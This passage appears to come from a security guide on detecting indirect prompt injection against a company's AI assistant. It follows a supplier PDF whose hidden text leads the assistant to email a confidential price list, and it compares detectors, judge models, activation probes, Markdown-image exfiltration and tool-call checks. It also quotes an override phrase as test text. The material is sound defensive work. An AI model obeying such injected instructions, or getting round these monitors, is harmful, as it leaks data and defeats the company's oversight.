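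| Test | Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thienpreecha and Subramanian | PromptGuard, extracted text only | 25.2% | About 2% |
| Thienpreecha and Subramanian | Their own detector, text and PDF structure | 99.8% | 4.0% |
| *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* | ProtectAI | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* | Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% |
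| *The Mirror Design Pattern* | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 44.4% | 5.1% |

The 2% and 5.1% are calculated from other figures in the two papers. ProtectAI looks like a decent detector here but a very poor one in Liu's comparison, which is a good reason to distrust any single accuracy figure on a product page.

The PDF test is the closest to the supplier's attack. PromptGuard missed three quarters of the injected files when given only their text. The detector that also used the files' structure missed two of 973, but it was trained on files from the same generator as the test files, which were all synthetic single pages. When Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested it on one hiding method they had left out of training, it rated the injected file as more suspicious than the harmless version only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

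Speed is rarely an obstacle to scanning inputs. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Prompt Guard 2 took 49 milliseconds per case, though the slowest 5% took at least 324. A much simpler linear classifier averaged 0.32 milliseconds. Checking a dozen tool results one by one with Prompt Guard 2 would add about half a second to an assistant's response time.

Long documents cause a subtler problem. A classifier can read only a limited stretch of text at a time, so many applications slide a window along the document and flag the whole if any window scores too high. If each window has a false positive rate *p* and the document has *N* windows, *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the rate for the document as

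1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

At a false positive rate of 1% per window, the formula gives a rate of 98% for a 2,000-word document, which the paper splits into 402 windows. The formula treats the windows as independent, but they overlap heavily, so the real rate would be lower, though still far above 1%. Under the same assumption, each window's rate would have to be about 0.0025% to keep the document's rate at 1%. A vendor's false positive rate for short prompts is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for a supplier's 2,000-word quotation.

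### A second model as judge

A company can avoid training a detector by asking another language model whether a text is meant to make the assistant do something the user did not request. If a clerk asks for a summary of a document that contains an instruction to email the price list, this second model can compare the instruction with the clerk's request, which a classifier that reads only the passage cannot do.

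Liu tested two judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, giving each the user's request and one tool result. The score was the probability that the judge's answer would begin with "Yes" rather than "No". At a 1% false positive rate, Qwen caught 57.4% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 54.3% of those in τ-bench, while Llama caught 55.3% and 78.3%. The best small classifiers did better with a fraction of the computation.

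How well a judge model detects attacks depends heavily on what its prompt asks. Liu's prompt asked about actions, and on BIPIA the Qwen judge caught more than 60% of each kind of code attack but only 1% of the attacks that altered how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu did not try other prompts, so a better one might close part of that gap. Changing the judge's prompt can alter its behaviour as much as changing the model can, so the event should record the versions of both.

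Judges seem to do better on harmless prompts with alarming words in them. *CourtGuard* (2025) tested a single judge and a panel of models arguing as if in court, running each on two underlying models. All four combinations correctly passed more than 90% of NotInject's prompts. But NotInject contains only harmless prompts, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. A judge can also be confused by the supplier's text in the same way as the assistant, because it has to read that text to assess it.

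### Harmless text that resembles an attack

NotInject comes from *InjecGuard* (2024), which named the problem "over-defense". Some classifiers had learned to flag any sentence containing words like "ignore" as malicious, regardless of the rest of the sentence. *CAPTURE* (2025) then placed NotInject's trigger words in harmless requests with realistic context, across six subject areas.

A language model wrote much of that material around chosen trigger words. To get text closer to what people type, Shire and Kim took 872 of their 1,472 harmless prompts from public collections of conversations and instructions. Their best classifier flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts in the main test and 31% of these 872. Raising the threshold did not solve this, because the classifier gave many harmless prompts high scores. In one training run, 32% of the full harmless set scored at least 0.9.

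They then retrained the classifier with 419 additional harmless prompts that resemble attacks. False alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on their own prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. A vendor that tested only on its own prompts could honestly report that it had fixed over-defence, even though its customers might notice no difference.

A security analyst in the SOC might ask the assistant why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is dangerous. Shire and Kim's simplest trained model gave a similar question a score of 0.717, and gave 0.850 to a request for help writing instructions that would resist hijacking. Exempting the SOC from the check would stop the interruptions, but it would also exempt an attacker who had stolen an analyst's login. Logging the score without blocking the request is safer than either blocking analysts or exempting them.

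Company policies consist largely of commands, which are harmless because they are addressed to staff. Shire and Kim's best classifier flagged 59% of the public prompts with explicit instructions, such as to adopt a role or run a script, compared with 25% of the other public prompts. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* also attributes Prompt-Guard-86M's 69% false positive rate to benign instructions, because the classifier could not distinguish a how-to guide from an injection without the user's question. The paper's own detector also reads that question. Its detection rate was 10.6 percentage points higher than ProtectAI's and its false positive rate was less than half as high, although its developers ran the test themselves.

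Shire and Kim used only English, so their results can't predict how well detectors will work on Polish quotations. A list of English phrases will not match Polish instructions, and a classifier trained mostly on English might miss attacks or flag harmless text. The company can measure false alarms without any examples of attacks by running its detectors over last year's Polish quotations and counting the flags. To estimate recall, someone has to write attacks in Polish, or translate existing ones, and insert them into copies of the quotations.

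### Hidden text and document provenance

If the text that software extracts from a page differs from what a person would see on it, the page may contain hidden text, whatever its wording. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) first looks for passages resembling known injections, then turns that part of the page into an image, runs character recognition on it, and reports any suspicious words missing from the image.

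Murray ran the tool on the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly, for a false positive rate of about 0.092%. Two of the errors came from letters outside the English alphabet and one from very small print, both of which are common in commercial documents. The tool also found the hidden prompts in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected, but he had found many of them by searching the web for well-known injection phrases, and the tool's default list contains similar ones. That list mostly concerns job applications and paper reviews, so a company would need to add phrases about prices, payments and email before relying on the tool.

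The tool took 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop, and 44 seconds per document on the second collection, where most documents were shorter. The clerk won't wait a minute for every summary, but the company could run the comparison when a file arrives in the supplier folder, before anyone asks about it.

Provenance signals describe the document's history rather than its text. Four of them are worth logging:

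- **Source.** The supplier folder accepts files from outside, while only the sales team can edit the price list. An instruction in the first deserves more suspicion than the same words in the second.
- **Age.** A document that arrived this morning has had less chance to attract complaints or a proper scan than one the company has used for years.
- **Change history.** Zhang and colleagues recommend watching for sudden updates, since an attacker may edit a public document or repository that many people already trust.
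- **Content hash.** Besides exposing tampering, a hash lets the company reuse an earlier scan of an identical file instead of paying for another, provided the detector's version has not changed.

The same signals are more useful when compared across many requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for documents that repeatedly appear before safety violations, and for any document that dominates search results in unrelated conversations, which may mean somebody wrote it to be retrieved as often as possible. Harmless documents can also dominate search results, such as a popular holiday policy in December.

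Provenance alone is not enough to identify the supplier's attack, because nearly every quotation is new and comes from outside the company. Blocking files for those reasons would make the assistant useless to the purchasing department. Provenance can still help, because an attacker who can easily reword a sentence may find it much harder to make an outside file look like a two-year-old document from the finance team, as long as the company's own systems record the file's history instead of copying it from the file.

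### What the input layer logs for the supplier's PDF

The clerk's request brings three texts into the context, and each produces an event under the trace identifier t-5f90. The values are invented.

| Field | Clerk's prompt | Supplier's PDF | Price list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:08 | 09:14:10 | 09:14:19 |
| Source | Staff number 20417 | q-311, external supplier | p-07, internal, confidential |
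| History | – | Arrived today, no earlier version | Two years old, last edited Monday |
| Invisible characters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phrase rules matched | None | None | None |
| Schema check | – | Passed | Passed |
| Distance from ordinary inputs (limit 1.00) | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Injection classifier, version 6 (threshold 0.80) | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Comparison with the visible page | – | Queued for tonight | Passed on Monday |

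The PDF has the highest classifier score of the three, 0.31, but that is still far below the threshold, so the application lets the text through. The comparison that might have exposed the white lettering will run about twelve hours too late. The price list enters the context at 09:14:19, twelve seconds before the email goes out. At that point, the SIEM has a record that the model's context contains both an outside document and a confidential file.

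## The model layer: signals from inference

The model must generate the request to send the email in the twelve seconds between the price list entering the context and the email going out. Running a model to produce text is called inference, and it leaves two kinds of trace. Anyone who can time a request and count its tokens can collect the first kind. The second kind is the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, which only the organisation running the model can read. Vendors may call both "model monitoring", but the two kinds require different access and fail for different reasons.

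### Signals visible from outside

| Signal | What it measures | Why an attack may change it | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | Tokens going in and coming out, per model call | Oversized documents; loops | Longer standing instructions; a new model that splits text differently |
| Latency | Time to the first token and to the last | Extra steps; very long inputs | A busy server |
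| Refusal rate | Share of a session's requests that the model declines | Someone rewording a forbidden request | An update that makes the model stricter or more lenient |
| Tool-use frequency | Tool calls per request | Injected instructions that add actions | A new tool, or a clearer description of an old one |
| Token entropy | How uncertain the model is about the next token | Garbled or conflicting text | Another language, model or prompt template |

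Entropy is the only one that needs a formula. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*, the entropy of that step in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Suppose the model is completing "Delivery takes" and assigns nonzero probability to only four tokens: "two" with probability 0.5, "three" with 0.25, and "four" and "six" with 0.125 each. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. If "two" has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Averaging the entropy over all the tokens in an answer gives one number for the event.

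A customer can calculate this entropy only if the provider returns token probabilities. If the provider returns only the few most likely tokens, the sum omits the rest and is too low. Providers have a reason to withhold token probabilities, which Zhang and colleagues list among the ways a model can leak memorised training data. "Response entropy" may also refer to how evenly the characters in the finished text are distributed, which requires no token probabilities. Ordinary English scores a little over 4 bits per character on that measure, so a threshold in bits means little unless the event records which entropy it uses.

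In *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks in Generative AI Systems*, Alshammari and Alsaleh (2026) tested external signals on a gateway in front of Phi-3 Mini, a small open model. They used 900 attacks and 200 harmless prompts. SIEM rules caught 81 attacks that a keyword filter had missed. A rule for unusual refusal rates caught 41 of these, and a rule for sudden jumps in token count caught seven. An anomaly detector trained on harmless traffic caught more. In 74% of the detections that only it made, response entropy was above 4.2 bits and latency was more than 1.8 standard deviations above normal.

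These results are encouraging for refusals, which attackers tend to accumulate while they experiment. The entropy result is harder to interpret because the attacks and the harmless prompts came from different public collections, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. The supplier's attack might not raise entropy anyway, because each token is nearly certain when a model copies an email address out of a document.

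All of these signals also change without an attack. If version 15 of the assistant's standing instructions is 600 tokens longer than version 14, every model call grows by 600 tokens. Alshammari and Alsaleh advise recalibrating after any change of model, prompt template or application domain. They also record queueing time separately from processing time, which helps to distinguish a busy server from a strange request. Comparing a request with others from the same few minutes also helps, because a busy server slows them all. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that one common measure of drift raised frequent false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 samples.

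### How a probe works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. The software normally discards the activations once it has the next token, but a small classifier called a probe can read them before then.

To train one, engineers run labelled examples of attacks and harmless text through the model and save the activations. The training procedure then finds a weight for each number. If *x*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the token's score is

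*z*ₜ = *w* · *x*ₜ + *b*

and 1/(1 + e^(−*z*ₜ)) converts that score into a probability. This is a linear probe, because the score is only a weighted sum.

Some probes use activations from a single position. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes one that takes them after the model has processed its input and before it generates the first token of its reply. Other probes score every token and then combine the scores, and how they combine them matters a great deal for long documents.

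Suppose a quotation has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 are a hidden instruction. The instruction's tokens each score 5, the rest score −1, and the probe flags anything above 0. The mean over the whole document is −0.88, so the probe misses the attack. Taking the highest single score gives 5 and catches it, but one stray token with a score of 5 would also get a harmless quotation flagged. Taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens avoids both errors, because the instruction still scores 5 while the stray token's window averages only −0.4.

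The last step is to set the threshold. Engineers usually run the probe on harmless traffic and pick the score that only a chosen share of that traffic, such as 1%, exceeds.

Probes are popular because they reuse activations the model has already computed, so they add little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

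### Probes on Claude and Gemini

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first production system, which used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs and had no probe. The classifiers were trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules. They were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions its developer wants it to refuse, in this case mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and made the system refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries.

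Testers found ways around classifiers that evaluated inputs and outputs separately. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the prompt, and then looked for ways to reduce the compute it needed. In the final system, a linear probe scores every exchange while Claude is generating its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

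| System | Compute, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 test queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

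The refusal figure for the final system comes from running it in shadow mode on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to compute if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

The saving in compute is large, but the other gains are less clear. Anthropic's announcement compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the original system's 0.38% and calls it an 87% drop. But the older design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, and both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one, so the probe doesn't explain most of that drop. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, which is too few to rank the two systems confidently.

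The better reason to combine a probe with a classifier is that they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the external classifiers' scores agreed more with each other than with the probe's, and a probe combined with one classifier let through fewer attacks than two classifiers did. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the external classifiers did.

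Google DeepMind's work is more informative about where probes fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes without long prompts, then tested them on prompts that approached Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
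|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean score | 1.05% | 0.5% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 16.78% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Google's selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The simplest probe missed almost every long attack, for the same reason that the mean fails on the 1,000-token quotation. Using the highest moving average solved that problem but flagged more than one in eight ordinary long prompts. In the probe Google selected, a small neural network first processes the activations. The probe then takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Training a probe on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

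The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model judge. Kramár and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores, and this combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or the judge alone, although the error bars were wide. They say their findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini products. In their tests, the selected probe missed 42% of attacks disguised to avoid detection, and the judge missed 21%.

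Both companies were looking for users who ask for something forbidden. The purchasing clerk asks for a summary, and the attack is in the document, so a company can't tell from these results how well a probe would catch that attack.

### Probes for injected instructions

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied a case much closer to the supplier's PDF. They trained probes on six open models to detect injected instructions in tool results, using AgentDojo, one of the simulated environments in Liu's comparison.

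Their first finding is that such probes can score well in the standard tests by learning when injections tend to arrive. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained in the standard way scored 0.97 or more, but a classifier that used only the position in the conversation and the length of the text reached 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the model. It could do this because injections in these tests arrive at predictable moments and usually make the tool result longer.

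*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) had already given this warning for a single agent that operates web pages. High scores can mislead in another way. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a monitoring model with an AUROC of 0.94 that could make agents less successful when its predictions triggered an intervention.

Kale and Vishwanath then retrained their probes with two kinds of harmless example added: the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a notice formatted to look like an injection.

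| Median over six models | Standard, familiar applications | Retrained, familiar applications | Standard, new applications | Retrained, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment without the injection, flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes, flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people, flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Successful attacks, caught | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

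The first three rows use the default threshold of 0.5. The last row uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool results in the training applications, and it counts only attacks that the agent obeyed.

False alarms matter because a probe usually serves as a first filter, and a slower model then checks whatever it flags. With the default threshold and familiar applications, the standard probe would flag 315,000 of every million tool results, and the retrained probe would flag 74,000. At one second per check, the slower model would take about 88 hours to check the standard probe's flags and 21 hours to check the retrained probe's.

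A company that installs a ready-made probe is using it on a new application, where the choice of threshold matters as much as the training. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold on the new application's own normal traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the retrained one only 74%. A simple word-frequency classifier, which needs no access to the model, also caught 87%. It did badly only when its threshold came from another application, catching 38% compared with the retrained probe's 82%. So a company that can calibrate on its own traffic may gain little detection from a probe, though it would still save computation. None of these tests included attackers who adapt to the probe.

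### When the model changes under the probe

A probe's weights are fitted to one version of one model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that most probes still work when the model's numbers are stored at lower precision, but fine-tuning often makes them unreliable. The activations usually still contain the information, but no longer in the place the probe reads.

Checking how well the probe ranks attacks above harmless text can miss a rise in false alarms. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is set so that 1% exceed it. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the ranking does not change, but about 15% of harmless prompts now exceed the threshold.

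Something similar happens with real models. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe and its threshold fixed while replacing the model with a newer public version. The false positive rate at least doubled from its target of 1% in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one other. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any comparison.

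The company can easily correct this by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it again. In the nine comparisons of Shire and Kim's first phase, this returned the false positive rate to its target without any new labels. The stored prompts need protection, since someone who can tamper with even a small share of them can make the probe miss almost everything it is meant to detect.

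### Attention patterns and written reasoning

For each token a model processes, components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens to determine how much each contributes. Attention Tracker, a 2025 detector that Kale and Vishwanath describe, uses heads whose focus shifts to an injected instruction. In the clerk's case, such a detector would look for weight moving from her request for a summary to the hidden sentences in the PDF. It needs no training on attacks, but Alshammari and Alsaleh note that many customers of hosted models cannot obtain attention weights. Self-hosting does not always make them available, because fast attention software often avoids storing the full set.

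TaskTracker, another detector from 2025, compares the model's activations before and after it reads outside data. The rest of the conversation stays fixed, so this method avoids the main shortcut that Kale and Vishwanath found in standard probes.

Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. If the assistant wrote "the document asks me to email the price list, so I will", a second model or an analyst could catch the attack from that sentence alone. Howard's quiz gives some grounds for checking this text, because both assistants remarked on the hidden problem. But a model can leave out whatever actually led it to act, so it would prove little if the reasoning didn't mention the supplier's instructions. The reasoning belongs in the same restricted store as the rest of the conversation.

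### Who can use which signals

| Signal | Customer of a hosted model | Organisation running its own model | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts, latency, refusals, requested tool calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token probabilities | If the provider returns them | Yes | Yes |
| Written reasoning | In full, in summary or not at all | Yes, if the model produces it | Yes |
| Activations and attention | Usually not | Yes | Yes, for all customers |
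| Which files are confidential, which addresses are new | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

Although the provider has the best access to the model, it knows the least about the company. Its probe might detect that a document contains instructions, but only the company's own systems record that p-07 is confidential and that nobody has written to the outside address before.

Providers would therefore help by passing on their detections, though customers already see some of the effects. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. For customers who let Claude operate a computer, Anthropic's documentation describes classifiers that look for injections in screenshots and steer Claude to ask the user for confirmation before acting. A company using that feature should log every unexpected request for confirmation, because it may be the only trace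 of the detection that reaches the SIEM. If a service returns a filter verdict or a reason for stopping, the event should include that too.

Anthropic's engineers report that single injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time in one benchmark. They still say that probes, classifiers and training shape only what an agent tends to do, and they rely on access restrictions to set a hard limit on what it can reach.

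### What the model layer logs for the supplier's PDF

The example company uses a hosted model that returns neither token probabilities nor activations. Its events for trace t-5f90 contain the following invented values.

| Signal | This request | Normal range for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 3 | 1–5 |
| Tool calls requested | 2 | 0–4 |
| Input tokens, all calls | 19,400 | 2,000–45,000 |
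| Output tokens | 520 | 100–1,500 |
| Time spent in the model | 14 seconds | 2–25 seconds |
| Refusals | 0 | 0–1 |
| Token entropy | Not returned | – |
| Activation probe | No access | – |

None of this would raise an alert. The normal ranges are wide because staff also ask the assistant to compare quotations with the price list, which takes several model calls and opens the same file. A separate baseline for summaries would work better, since most summaries need one model call and no tools. To use that baseline, the software has to label the clerk's request as a summary when it arrives. The software will also flag the next colleague who asks for a summary and a comparison in one sentence.

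If the company ran its own model, a probe could score the activations after the PDF enters the context at 09:14:10 and before the model requests the price list. The software could then hold that request while a slower model checked the document. But the supplier's instructions are ordinary sentences with no special formatting. Kale and Vishwanath's retrained probes flagged a median of 58% of attacks written that way in new applications at the default threshold.

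## The output layer: answers, tool calls and data leaving the system

The attack has passed the input checks and stayed within every normal range at the model layer. It still has to get the price list out of the company, which it can do only through the model's output.

The output layer covers everything the model produces that can have an effect outside it, including answers shown to the user, tool calls, files the assistant writes, and notes it saves to memory for use in later conversations. Some checks score or search the model's text, while others compare its actions with facts about the user, the data and the destination.

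Text can also cause an action. If an answer contains an image's address, the clerk's browser contacts that address to display the image, and the address can carry data to whoever runs the server. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists four ways injected instructions can send data out.

| Route | What sends the data | What the user has to do | Where it leaves a record |
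|---|---|---|---|
| Image in the answer | The browser, on displaying it | Nothing | The answer's text; web proxy logs |
| Link in the answer | The browser, on opening it | Click | The answer's text; web proxy logs |
| Tool call | The client | Nothing, unless the application asks for confirmation | The tool-call event; the receiving service's log |
| Covert channel | A pattern of tool calls that an outsider can observe | Nothing | The number and timing of calls |

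Covert channels are slow. If each call reveals one bit, leaking an 8 KB price list takes 64,000 calls, and a limit on calls per request would stop the leak almost immediately. One bit can still matter if it answers a question such as whether the company plans to renew a contract.

### Searching the text

A harmful-content classifier scores text for things like threats, abuse or instructions for a crime. It helps catch a phishing email that an employee asks the model to write, but it won't flag a confidential price list, because that text does harm only if the wrong person reads it.

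Leak detection looks for particular data instead. Sobolik and George recommend searching answers for access keys and masking them. Keys are fairly easy to find because many have a fixed prefix and length. Card numbers contain a check digit, which lets software discard nine in ten random 16-digit numbers. One in ten still passes, so a company with 16-digit order numbers will get false alarms.

The price list has no such pattern, so software can compare outgoing text with the confidential documents in the model's context, for example by counting runs of eight words that appear in both. Zhang and colleagues suggest logging how much retrieved content an answer reproduces verbatim. A high share is fine in an answer shown to the clerk, who is allowed to open the file anyway, but alarming in a message to an outside address. The event should therefore record the recipient along with the scan result.

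If a scanner detects sensitive data but the event records no redaction, Zhang and colleagues would treat this as a high-priority incident. They also compare the model's raw answer with the version the user received. If the two are nearly identical even though the scanner raised a flag, the redaction probably isn't working.

### Canary tokens

A canary token is a unique string planted in data so that finding it elsewhere proves a leak. Zhang and colleagues propose planting one in a customer's context on a shared service and scanning other customers' answers for it. The company could add a fictitious product with a long random code to its price list and scan outgoing mail for the code. Chance matches are practically impossible, but the scan needs a list of places where the code may legitimately appear, such as the clerk's own screen.

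Canaries can miss partial copies. Suppose the list has 500 rows, five of which are canaries, and a leak copies 100 rows at random. The chance that it includes at least one canary is

1 − (400 × 399 × 398 × 397 × 396) / (500 × 499 × 498 × 497 × 496) ≈ 0.67

A leak of the ten best-selling products would contain no canaries, because canaries are fictitious products and have no sales. The sales team also has to know about the canaries, or someone will eventually quote a customer a price for one.

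### Links and images

Willison, whose weblog has 45 posts on this kind of data theft, calls the image version "Markdown exfiltration", after the formatting language that many chatbots use. The technique has outlasted several fixes. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that put data from a user's inbox into a link and relied on the user to click it. The flaw was discovered in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. Amazon fixed a similar flaw in Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links. In a 2026 post, Willison links to a flaw that Ayush Paul found in Claude's web-fetching tool. The tool's design had impressed Willison because it was meant to prevent such leaks.

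Blocking outside images closes that route whatever the malicious document contains. Microsoft calls this a deterministic defence, as opposed to a probabilistic one such as a classifier, which only makes an attack less likely to succeed. Google blocks them in Gemini, according to a statement quoted by the security vendor Checkmarx. Checkmarx also says it demonstrated an automatic leak in Copilot Chat, which Microsoft did not commit to fixing because it did not consider the leak a vulnerability. Vendors evidently disagree about who is responsible, so a company should test its own assistant with a harmless outside image.

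A blocked image is still worth logging, along with its domain, the length of its URL and whether the application would have loaded it automatically. A long URL alone is weak evidence of an attempt to send data out, since many ordinary download links contain long random strings.

### Scoring an answer as it streams

Chat applications usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. If a check runs only on the finished answer, it can use the full text, but either the user has to wait for it or the text is already on the screen when the check flags a problem. Checking the text as it streams makes it possible to cut the answer off partway, but each decision is then based on incomplete text.

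In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) compared how well detectors trained on whole answers perform on finished and partial ones. They collected about 29,000 prompts with answers, 44% of them harmful, and labelled the harmful words automatically. They also used the word labels to train a streaming monitor, which scores each new token and stops the answer after a set number of harmful tokens.

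| Detector | Harmful answers caught, 1.5B model | Harmless answers flagged, 1.5B model | Harmful answers caught, 7B model | Harmless answers flagged, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer detector, finished answers | 98.3% | 1.9% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Whole-answer detector, partial answers | 98.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| Streaming monitor | 98.0% | 2.1% | 97.2% | 2.3% |

"1.5B" and "7B" are the sizes of the underlying models in billions of parameters. The false alarm figures are calculated from the paper's recall on harmless answers.

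Running a whole-answer detector on a stream is a bad idea, since it would have interrupted between a fifth and a third or more of the harmless answers. At the smaller size, the streaming monitor nearly matched the whole-answer detector run on finished answers. At the larger size it did better than that detector, but the larger whole-answer detector also did worse than the smaller one, which suggests a problem with the larger detector's training. All the test answers came from the same collection as the training data, so a company should expect worse results on its own traffic.

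The monitor stopped about half of the harmful answers within their first 10% of tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. When Li and colleagues required ten harmful tokens instead of one to stop an answer, the share of flagged answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, but recall fell from about 99% to 91%.

Stopping an answer early is only useful if the part already on screen is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* tested this for Anthropic's streaming classifier. The researchers took the attacks that only the output classifier had blocked and cut each answer at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold. A language model compared these fragments with answers from a model that does not refuse and judged 117 fragments harmful, so the classifier stopped too late in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts.

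Stopping a response partway through works less well for leaked data than for harmful advice. If the software stops a response after 18%, a dangerous set of instructions may still be useless, but a 500-row price list will already have leaked 90 prices. An access key is usable as soon as its last character appears, and it may arrive split across two pieces of the stream. The software therefore has to hold back at least as many characters as the longest pattern it searches for, and delay links until it has checked the whole address.

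Tool calls avoid this problem. The client can't send an email from half a tool call, so it has to wait for the complete request, and a check can examine every argument before the client runs the call.

### Checks on tool calls

The table applies five checks to the assistant's request to send the email.

| Check | What it compares | Result for the supplier's attack | Harmless event that fails the check |
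|---|---|---|---|
| Argument limits | The call's values with a fixed limit or past values | Passes: one recipient, one attachment | An unusually large year-end order |
| Rights | The user's permissions with those the call uses | Passes: the clerk may email anyone | A manager has delegated a task without updating permissions |
| Destination | The recipient's domain with a year of mail logs | Fails: no earlier mail | The first message to a new supplier |
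| Approval | The action with a record of confirmation | Passes: company policy requires none | The confirmation record arrives late |
| Data label | The attachment's classification with the destination | Fails: confidential file, outside address | An agreed disclosure to a partner |

Zhang and colleagues illustrate argument limits with a payment tool that normally handles less than $1,000. A request for far more should trigger an immediate block. Fixed limits work from the first day, whereas limits based on past values need data from earlier calls.

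Comparing the agent's rights with the user's matters most when the agent has its own account with broader access. If a junior employee's request leads the agent to delete a customer record that the employee could not have deleted directly, the event should show a mismatch. To allow this comparison, Sobolik and George recommend attaching the user's identity and permissions to each request and checking them before a tool runs. In the running example, the assistant uses the clerk's account, so the two sets of rights are identical and there is no mismatch to detect.

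An approval requirement would have given the clerk a chance to stop the email. Microsoft uses one in Outlook, where Copilot can draft a message but the user has to send it. For companies that let agents act alone, Zhang and colleagues suggest counting how often high-impact actions run without a recorded approval. They also propose measuring how soon people reverse an agent's actions, since a run of quick reversals suggests the agent is malfunctioning or under attack.

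Approvals also have weaknesses. A clerk who confirms twenty routine emails a day may stop reading them. In a separate post for developers, Microsoft warns that a tool can change after a user has approved it, so the approval may cover behaviour the user never saw. If a hash of the tool's code and description is logged with both the approval and the call, a mismatch would reveal the change.

These checks produce events that a SOC already knows how to handle. Whether a domain appears in last year's mail logs is a yes-or-no question, and the answer doesn't depend on the language of the quotation or the version of a classifier. An injection score of 0.31 needs much more interpretation. The existing rules for outgoing mail may work unchanged, provided the event records the user separately from the software that acted.

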